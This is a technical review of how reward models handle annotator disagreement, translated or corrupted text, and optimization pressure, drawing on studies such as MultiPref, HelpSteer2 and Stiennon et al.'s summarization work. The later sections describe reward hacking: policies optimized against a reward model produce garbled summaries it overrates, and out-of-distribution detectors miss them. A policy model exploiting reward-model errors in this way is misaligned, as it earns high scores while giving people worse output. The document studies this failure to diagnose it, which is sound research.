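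A reward model trained on the majority vote of five annotators can be perfectly calibrated to its own labels. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the model correctly predicts an 84% chance that a new panel of five would choose A. That is 14 points too high as a prediction of what one person would choose, and a test against majority labels would never reveal the error. The error also carries over to the policy. With β = 1 and a policy that starts at 50/50, majority labels from panels of 25 would move the policy to 98/2 instead of 70/30.

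Recalibration can correct some of this overconfidence. With panels of five, the margins in the table are 1.9 to 2.2 times those for single votes, so a temperature of about 2 nearly corrects all three rows. With panels of 25, the ratio ranges from about 4 to 7, so no single temperature corrects all three. In either case, the developer has to fit the temperature to individual votes, because fitting it to majority labels would preserve the overconfidence.

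### How often people disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree in two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge, so such pairs are common enough to matter.

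The original public release of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it learns from few such pairs. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for all the pairs.

They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten kinds. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Source of disagreement | What annotators differ on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
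|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
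| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as impossible for the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is present and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

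Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. If they are right, taking the majority vote discards information about the population rather than removing noise from the labels. The table supports their conclusion, since errors play a part in at most a quarter of the splits. But when three of the researchers labelled a further 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa was 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A plausible reason for a split also doesn't prove that the same annotators would vote the same way again. Asking them twice would show which tastes are stable and which are passing.

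### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings directly from majority labels. Its average margin was 1.57 on pairs with an agreed winner and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. On diverging pairs it was 1.22, much closer to the margin for an agreed winner than one would hope. It rose to 1.34 on the most sharply divided of these pairs, where annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

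Training on every vote shrank the margins for all kinds of pairs, but diverging pairs still received margins similar to those of agreed pairs. In theory, it should fix this, because the target margin for an evenly divided pair is then zero. For a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref, the average probability given to the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

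The team also tested whether a small margin indicates that people disagree. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a diverging pair has a smaller margin than a non-diverging pair. Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref when trained with majority labels and 0.44 with all votes. On HelpSteer2 they scored 0.48 and 0.49. All four values are slightly below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Two much larger open reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40. Training on all votes can correct a model's overall confidence, but these models did not learn which pairs people disagree on.

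Even a perfect margin would not distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. It would be zero if everybody found two responses equally good and voted at random, and also if half the population strongly preferred A and the other half strongly preferred B.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected many more votes per item, which gives a better view of the most disputed cases. They used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They gathered 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 750 responses, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. They then scored the responses with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench. The scores correlated with the average human rating across the full set, but substantially less on the responses whose ratings varied most. Score differences between paired responses also correlated less with human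 preferences on the most disputed pairs.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as poorer calibration. However, the correlation measures how well the scores track people's average opinion. Doubling all the scores wouldn't change it, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident.

Part of the fall would occur with any model. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is close to 3, so disputed responses have similar averages and a model has less variation to predict. Each average also has a standard error of about 0.28, even with 25 ratings. The most disputed 2% is only 15 responses, but the smallest subset of pairs still contained 300, so small samples don't explain the whole fall. A useful benchmark would be how well half of the annotators predict the average of the other half on the same items. The result shows that reward scores are a worse guide on disputed responses, but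 without this benchmark it doesn't show how much better a reward model could do.

### Soft labels and rewards for honest probabilities

Collecting ten votes on every pair is expensive. A developer with only one vote per pair can still train a model to predict the share of people who prefer each response, by using a reward whose average is highest when the model predicts the true share. One such reward is the Brier reward, which is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If 70% of people choose response B, a model that always gives B a probability of 1 gets an average reward of 0.70. Predicting 0.5 raises the average to 0.75, and predicting 0.7 raises it to 0.79, the maximum. The log reward, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, has the same optimum but penalizes confident mistakes far more.

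Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used these rewards to train autoraters, which are language models that compare two responses and write down a probability. They compared two ways to use 50,000 labels, supervised training on soft labels for 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and reinforcement learning with the Brier or log reward on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. They tested the trained autoraters on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. In the table, MSE is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the share of the ten votes.

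| Method | Gemma-2-9B MSE | Gemma-2-9B ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B MSE | Qwen-2.5-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's own probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Soft labels, no written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest MSE on both models. On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE and a lower MSE than both soft labels and the log reward, so Li and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on all measures does not hold for that model.

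Even the best predictions had an MSE of 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28. Chance variation in ten votes contributes at most 0.025 to the MSE, and subtracting that still leaves a typical error of about 0.23. A model with an error this large would often fail to distinguish a 50/50 split from a 70/30 one.

Li and colleagues also conclude that, for a fixed budget, collecting one vote on each of many prompts is better than collecting ten votes on each of a few. This is plausible, but their comparison changes both the training method and the data. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the text of the target number, and its loss doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is. Soft labels might do better with a loss that measures distance between probabilities.

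The biggest limitation is that the votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas. The researchers also checked their models on 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three human annotators. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority label 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence that the model picks the right winner, but it doesn't test whether 70% of people prefer a response when the model predicts that 70% will.

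In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels for ordinary reward models. They trained Bradley–Terry models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested them on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Training on soft labels gave a Brier score of 0.236. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, even though it picked the right response 57% of the time.

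On RewardBench, where most pairs are meant to have a clear winner, the same majority-trained model did better than the soft-label one, with an accuracy of 75.9% against 71.7% and a Brier score of 0.194against 0.209. With HelpSteer3 as the training dataset instead, the soft-label model did better on both benchmarks. Soft labels seem to help most reliably where people are likely to disagree.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a small policy. The models trained on soft and majority labels performed similarly in best-of-n, but during PPO training the policy optimized against the majority-trained model quickly got worse. This fits the earlier argument that best-of-n depends only on the order of responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the margins. They measured quality with a larger reward model instead of human ratings, and that model may share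 some of the smaller models' errors.

### A few reward models that vote

A reward model trained on soft labels still gives each response a single score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several reward models, each of which prefers the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of models that prefer a response equals the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, for example, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer A. The disagreement among these models is meant to represent disagreement among people, whereas in the ensembles discussed in later sections it is meant to reveal a model's lack of knowledge.

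A small set of reward models can closely match the share p of a population that prefers response A. If we draw k people at random and build one reward model to copy each person's preferences, the share of models that score A higher will differ from p by chance, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). For eight models, that is at most about 0.03, however large and varied the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard in general, even for a single prompt with known shares, so practical methods have to approximate.

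Their method builds the set one model at a time. It fits the first model to the soft labels, calculates how far the current set's votes are from the human shares on each pair, and trains the next model on those gaps. It then readjusts the weights and repeats. They tried sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes derived from model scores. On all four, a set of two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single model that only picks a winner could achieve. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

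Halpern and colleagues compared their sets of models with the best possible model that only picks a winner, which is an easier baseline to beat than it sounds. On a pair where annotators prefer A 70/30, a model that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.09, while an ordinary reward model with a margin of 0.85 predicts 0.70 and has no error. The experiment didn't compare the sets with a single calibrated probability, so it doesn't show that several models predict the human split better than one.

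With several reward models, a developer can train a separate policy on each, then show users several answers, let them select the policy they like, or pick one at random according to the weights. This is useful only if the models rank responses differently. Halpern and colleagues had each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings did differ, though least on a small dataset of Reddit summaries.

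### A mean and a variance for each response

Another approach keeps a single model but has it predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. Each annotator's opinion of the response counts as a draw from that distribution. A controversial response can then have the same mean as a bland one and a larger s. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the probability that A beats B is

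p = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Zhang and colleagues built such a model and trained it using the strength of the votes. The model predicts a tie if the two draws differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. Training matches these predictions to the shares of annotators who gave each label. The AUROC for finding diverging pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy as ordinary reward models. A version that ignored ties and strength reached 0.55 and 0.57, and its accuracy fell to 53% and 57%. A simpler alternative, which predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, at 0.65. These scores are better than guessing, but a developer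 who relied on them would still miss many divided pairs and wrongly flag many others.

Comparisons that record only a winner leave a gap in what such a model can learn. Suppose the means of two responses are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1. The formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. If the means are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 3, it gives 76% again. Fang and colleagues prove this in general: multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no preference probability, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. No quantity of winner-only data can determine the scale. (The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' model do fix it, which may be one reason why vote strength helped.)

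Fang and colleagues close the gap by adding information about individual responses. They use two quality thresholds as anchors and give each response two labels, one for whether it exceeds each threshold. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example, a response that has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

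Anchors improved the models trained on HelpSteer3 on both benchmarks. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RewardBench accuracy rose from 79.4% for soft-label Bradley–Terry to 83.8%, and the Brier score on human preferences fell from 0.267 to 0.246. After training on MultiPref, anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 80.4% but did not improve predictions of human preferences, which had a Brier score of 0.239, compared with 0.236 for soft labels without anchors.

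It isn't clear that fixing the scale caused the gains. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by 3 doesn't change which response to a prompt ranks highest, even under a rule that subtracts a multiple of s from r, so the ambiguity proved by Fang and colleagues doesn't affect best-of-n selection. The gains could also come from the anchor labels, which a strong reward model or a DeepSeek language model acting as judge provides, because these labels add information that the other methods lacked. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would help to separate the two explanations.

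The source of the labels also makes the variance harder to interpret. The mathematics assumes that human votes and anchor labels come from the same distribution of opinion, but in the experiments one automatic score decides both labels for a response. A large s may therefore mean that the judge's score was hard to predict from the text, not that people would disagree about the response.

### Sampling a whole distribution of scores

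A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits poorly when half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4. With a mean of 2, it puts the most probability on a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the HelpSteer2 data with all votes included, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

The model uses a method from image generators. A frozen language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Guided by this list, a small network starts from random noise and removes the noise in ten steps to produce a reward. Different starting noise gives a different reward, so repeating the process 32 times gives a sample of the reward distribution. The method allows this distribution to have more than one peak. The main version was trained on 569,000 responses with ratings on up to 19 attributes,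 such as helpfulness and coherence.

Wang and colleagues tested it by comparing the sampled rewards with the ratings that several people gave the same response. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the observed ones. For helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the distance was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. So the model had learned something about individual responses, but it was still off by most of a rating point. For correctness, the distance was also lower than the baseline's, 0.85 against 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of distance.

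The model also produced separate peaks more often where people disagreed more. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Separate peaks are still an unreliable sign that people disagreed about any single response.

In a more practical test, Wang and colleagues had the model make no prediction on the 30% of pairs where its samples overlapped most. On a benchmark of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 81% to 88%. An ordinary reward model can similarly set aside the pairs with preference probabilities nearest 0.5, but the test did not include one for comparison.

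Diffusion may also be unnecessary for capturing the shape of the distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that models with a fixed set of categories are limited by how coarse the categories are, but the human ratings in this test have only five levels. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained can put probability on both ends of a five-point scale without diffusion. The baselines in this test were a fixed distribution of ratings, a fixed normal curve and a single predicted value. Beating them shows that predicting a distribution for each response is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that diffusion is the best way to do it.

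### One pooled probability or several groups

All four remedies preserve more information than a majority vote, but they differ in whether they produce a single probability or a set of viewpoints. The case for a single probability is strong when a developer has to release one policy without knowing who will use it, because predicting win rates then requires only the share of people who prefer a response. A developer can train a reward model to predict this share with soft labels or single votes, and test it against new votes, without sorting people into groups.

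Grouping annotators by their recorded traits also has problems. Halpern and colleagues point out that people with the same traits can still disagree sharply and that preferences change with context. Some splits come from mistakes rather than differences in viewpoint. If a quarter of annotators overlook a factual error, a set of reward models that matches the split among annotators will include models that favour the response with the error.

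However, a calibrated probability doesn't ensure that the policy will reflect the split. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones on every prompt, and the reference policy writes both equally often. The calibrated reward margin is 0.41. With β at 1, the best policy writes short answers 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, so the 40% almost never get the long answers they prefer. This imbalance comes from the optimization, since the reward model's predictions are correct.

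Pooling votes also discards how much people care. If 60% of people would gain slightly from response A and 40% would lose a great deal, A still wins the vote, although B might be better on average. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) that Bradley–Terry training on such mixed data acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. Because the votes themselves lack this information, a set of reward models fitted to the same votes has the same problem.

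Whether several policies would help depends on how the policy is chosen. In the example of short and long answers, a policy that always writes short ones gives 60% of people what they prefer. If users can choose between a short and a long policy, everyone can get the length they prefer. If the system instead picks a policy at random in proportion to the votes, users get the length they prefer only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than always writing short answers, although the answers are more varied and the minority sometimes gets the length it prefers.

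Letting users choose among policies works only if the policies correspond to preferences that real people hold consistently, and the share of annotators who prefer each answer can't establish this. Suppose half of annotators prefer the short answer to a cooking question and half prefer the short answer to a legal one. One policy that favours short answers and another that favours long ones would together match these shares perfectly. If the same half prefers short answers both times, each person can pick a policy that suits them on both questions. But if those who want a short cooking answer want a long legal one, and the other half wants the reverse, either policy gives every person the answer they don't prefer on one of the two questions.

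Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same shares, so they aim only to match the shares and don't claim to recover the groups. Telling the two populations apart requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and a dataset that stores only the share for each pair omits that information.

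## A reward model tested on translated and corrupted text

Even where annotators agree, a reward model may have to score text unlike anything in its training data. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a reward model stays calibrated under such a distribution shift. They used one open reward model, which the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a 2021 language model. Their test data came from Summarize From Feedback, a dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries of a text. The text is the prompt and the summaries are the responses. The reward model had been trained on this dataset, so the original English pairs served as the case without a distribution shift.

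### Translated prompts and summaries

The researchers used OPUS-MT, a set of open translation models, to translate the prompts, the responses or both. They tested French, German and Spanish separately and averaged the results.

| Text translated | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
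| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on average confidence.

The model was badly overconfident even on familiar English text. Anthropic's helpfulness models had similar accuracy but followed the logistic curve closely, so moderate accuracy doesn't explain the overconfidence.

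Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but barely changed confidence. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by about 6, which improved the ECE only because the model had been overconfident. The ECE fell by 3.7 points with translated prompts, not much less than the 5.5 points it rose with translated responses, though LeVine and colleagues describe calibration as relatively unaffected by the prompts.

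Temperature scaling on the English pairs probably wouldn't have solved the problem. For a rough calculation, suppose all margins in each row of the table have the same size. A temperature of about 2 then lowers confidence on English pairs to 72%, which matches the accuracy. The same temperature gives 68% confidence with translated prompts, slightly below the accuracy of 70%. With translated responses it gives 71%, which is still more than 5 points above the accuracy.

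The three languages gave nearly identical results, with an ECE between 19.2% and 20.5% for translated responses. But all three are closely related to English, so the averages are weak evidence for how the model would perform on Japanese or Hebrew.

The small loss of accuracy with translated prompts is less reassuring given that accuracy also fell less than the researchers expected when they replaced the prompts with completely random words. The model must therefore have scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarize. Such a model can reward good writing but can't detect factual errors in a fluent summary.

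### Randomly changed words

Translation gives only one size of shift from familiar text. To vary the size, LeVine and colleagues gave every word a fixed chance of a random change, which deleted the word, replaced it with a random one or inserted a random one. With a 25% chance per word, the phrase "whether this relationship can be fixed or not" became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They repeated each test ten times with different random changes.

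Corrupting the prompts again made little difference to calibration. Lightly corrupting the responses lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high, so calibration got worse. With heavier corruption, confidence fell quickly and caught up with accuracy. Calibration was worst for mildly corrupted responses, but for the most heavily corrupted ones it was better than on the original English.

A plausible reason is that mild corruption leaves many of the features the model relies on, such as length and familiar phrases, so the two summaries still get clearly different scores. Once nearly every word is random, neither summary has much left for the model to prefer, so the gap between their scores shrinks and the preference probability approaches 0.5.

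The recovery in calibration on the most heavily corrupted text has little practical value, since a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Low confidence is still the right response to gibberish. Mildly altered text is the greater danger because the model makes more mistakes on it than on the original text without becoming much less confident.

Translated responses gave results similar to those at a corruption rate of about 15%. LeVine and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had seen many languages before its reward training and could map them onto shared meanings. But names, numbers and relative length also survive translation, and a model could use them without understanding any French, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

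### Whether the original labels still apply

People judged only the original English summaries. If corruption removes the key fact from the better summary, a reader might now prefer the other one, but the test would still count a reward model as wrong for scoring that one higher.

If translation reversed people's preferences on 15% of pairs, independently of the model's errors, a model that still made the right choice 72.3% of the time would match the original labels only 65.6% of the time. That would account for the entire observed fall in accuracy. Translation into French probably reverses fewer preferences, but heavy word corruption could easily reverse more. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not hold at high corruption rates.

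*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports unreliable reward scores when a model evaluates translated responses, and suggests that distortion in the translation is the cause. New human judgments of the translated summaries would show how much of the 20% ECE comes from the reward model.

### Tests of newer reward models

Later studies have altered the inputs of much newer reward models, but they report accuracy or changes in probability rather than ECE on the altered inputs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on chat comparisons. It used five kinds of change to the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, such as substituting synonyms or translating the text. For each pair, it calculated how much the change lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct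 response.

Translating the responses significantly lowered this probability in 22 of the 26 models, swapping in synonyms did so in 20, and typos in the prompt did so in only 11. Many models besides the OpenAssistant one are therefore more sensitive to changes in the response than in the prompt.

The probability given to the correct response can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 because the model has rightly become less sure, or from 0.9 to 0.1 because it now makes a confident mistake. Zang and colleagues report an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, which doesn't distinguish these cases and so doesn't show whether a model became overconfident.

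They did find that the sensitivity matters for training. They chose five reward models with low sensitivity and five with high, and trained policies on altered and unaltered text. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on unaltered text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two ends of the sensitivity range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, and GPT-5, rather than people, judged the responses.

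*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing that confidence falls less than accuracy. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer. It scores a response by how much more likely the trained language model is to write it than the reference model is, using β log(π/π_ref). Razin and colleagues trained such models on mathematical comparisons and tested them on other comparisons with different wording. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 51.5%, which is close to guessing, while the average size of the margin between the two responses' scores fell only from 1.38 to 1.04.

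The result suggests severe overconfidence but can't prove it, because the paper reports margins in standard deviations of the scores on each test set. If all the scores had shrunk by the same factor, the reported margin would have stayed the same while the preference probabilities moved toward 0.5.

In the paper's general chat experiments, ordinary reward models with a scoring layer lost accuracy on paraphrased and translated text, but they were more robust than implicit reward models. According to the paper's theory, this is because training raises an implicit model's score for the exact words of a preferred response and can lower its score for a paraphrase. An ordinary model's score depends on an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to capture meaning.

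High accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't rule out these failures. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench and tested ten of its top models. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

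Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On the harder chat comparisons, this reduced the average accuracy lost when text was altered from 16.6 points to 8.7. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered pairs from 70.6% to 66.4%, so accuracy on altered pairs rose by only 3.6 points.

Newer reward models do better than older ones in languages other than English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beats earlier baselines on the translated benchmark. Yet in tests by Zang and colleagues, the same model assigned a significantly lower probability to the correct response after translation. Both results can hold if the model still ranks most translated pairs correctly but by smaller margins.

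Recent measurements of ECE use unaltered text. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE after Platt scaling of 2.8% for its own model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, ArmoRM had one of the larger drops under translation, with an effect size of 0.50. Its ECE on translated responses could therefore be much higher than 8.8%, or about the same if its accuracy and confidence fell by similar amounts.

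### A detector for unfamiliar text

If calibration fails on unfamiliar text, a developer could try to detect such text and send it to people. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from image classification called the energy score. A classifier produces one raw score per class, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) explains that energy, which is low when these scores are high, tends to be lower for familiar inputs. LeVine and colleagues replaced the class scores with the reward scores r₁ and r₂ of the two responses:

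S = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂).

A high S is meant to indicate an unfamiliar pair. Scores of 3 and 1 give S = −3.13, while scores of −1 and −3 give S = 0.87, although both pairs have a margin of 2 and a preference probability of 0.88. S is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher score, so the detector mostly flags pairs in which even the better response scores low.

S detected translated pairs with an AUROC of 72.8% when only the responses were translated, 63.1% when only the prompts were, and 77.1% when both were. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen translated pair has a higher S than a randomly chosen English one. These values are better than guessing but too low for practical use, and a simple language identifier would detect French far more accurately. If the study's false positive rate follows the usual convention, a threshold that lets 95% of English pairs pass also lets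 through about 71% of pairs with translated responses.

The score S also depends on a constant that comparison training leaves undetermined for each prompt. Adding 10 to both responses' rewards changes no preference prediction, but it lowers S by 10 and makes the pair look much more familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for an extra calibration step in uses such as safety gating.

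In practice, the level did carry some information. On corrupted text, the energy score detected shifts better than plain confidence, which depends only on the margin. This may be partly because a clean summary and a garbled summary of the same text share the free constant, so a model that has learned to score clear writing higher will give the garbled one a lower score and a higher S. Translating the prompt can change the constant itself, in a direction that training does not determine. This could explain why translated prompts were harder to detect, but another possible explanation is that the model generally gives prompts little weight.

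S would not measure familiarity even if the level were fixed. A reward model trained to predict ratings has a meaningful level, but it should give a low score to any bad summary, including one of a very familiar kind. A change in level also does not necessarily mean that the model's choice is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the raw scores drastically without much loss of accuracy. LeVine and colleagues tested whether S identifies translated or corrupted pairs, but not whether it identifies the pairs the reward model gets wrong.

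The detector has a worse problem when a policy is trained against the reward model. Random corruption doesn't depend on the scores, and LeVine and colleagues don't claim that it represents any real shift. Training changes the policy's responses in whatever way raises their scores, and higher scores mean lower energy, so the most overrated responses would look the most familiar to the detector. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward but weak independent validation, which is a more useful alarm for this case.

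Measuring familiarity directly may not be enough either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. As β increased, the responses moved closer to the reward model's training data in its internal representation, but disagreement among an ensemble of reward models rose at every step. A detector based on distance from the training data would therefore have rated the responses as less unusual while the reward models' uncertainty about them increased.

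## Predicted and actual preference as a summarizer is optimized

LeVine and colleagues took their summaries from an OpenAI project that had already studied a more dangerous kind of shift, in which the text changes because it is optimized for higher reward scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and compared how often the reward model predicted people would prefer the summaries with how often people did.

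### The comparison with human judges

The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the reference summaries, which people wrote for their own posts, averaged 0. A summary with a score of 1 therefore has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to a typical reference summary.

They used PPO to train a range of policies against the same reward model with different KL coefficients. For three of the project's policies, with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the KL divergence reached 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 respectively, so halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. One policy in the human comparison had a divergence of 250.

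Annotators compared summaries from each policy with the reference summaries. At low KL divergence, more optimization produced summaries that people liked better. As the divergence grew, people's preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually a higher predicted win rate went with a lower actual one. Stiennon and colleagues plot both rates but don't quote percentages, so the direction of the error is clearer than its size.

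Temperature scaling can't correct the predictions at this late stage, because the predicted win rate would still rise from one policy to the next while the actual rate falls. The reward model ranks the policies in the wrong order, which also defeats the argument that optimization needs only the right order.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the project, reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of reference summaries. Policies optimized further earned scores that human-written summaries almost never reached. The post also shows three summaries of a question from a 28-year-old asking if he is too old to take up gymnastics. The last, presumably from a heavily optimized policy, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It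 includes a lot of detail, which annotators generally valued, but no annotator would choose it over a plain statement of the question.

Overoptimization also occurs with metrics that are not learned. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models.

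The reward model predicted preferences much better under moderate optimization. The next table uses the project's final reward model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. In each row, one policy wrote both summaries in every pair.

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Reward model agrees with an annotator | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 68.6% |
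| 6.7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model agreed with annotators less often after reinforcement learning, but annotators also agreed less often with each other, though the 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. This is probably because the trained policy's summaries were closer in quality. So, as with Anthropic's reward model, lower agreement alone doesn't show that calibration got worse.

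That last policy had a KL divergence of only 14, and its reward model was trained on newer data. About 12,000 of the comparisons added for the final reward model included summaries from policies trained against the earlier reward model. Anthropic later used the same remedy routinely.

### Overconfidence from selection alone

Part of the gap between predicted and actual preference would appear even if the policy never wrote anything unusual. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score of a randomly chosen response is then right on average. But best-of-16 keeps the response with the highest score, which here is the one with the most positive error, and that error averages 0.88. The reward model therefore predicts that the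 chosen response has about a 71% chance of being preferred to a typical one, when the true figure is 50%.

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model's error in predicting preferences grows with n, the number of samples drawn per prompt. The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy has a known formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so the error can be plotted against how far the policy has moved.

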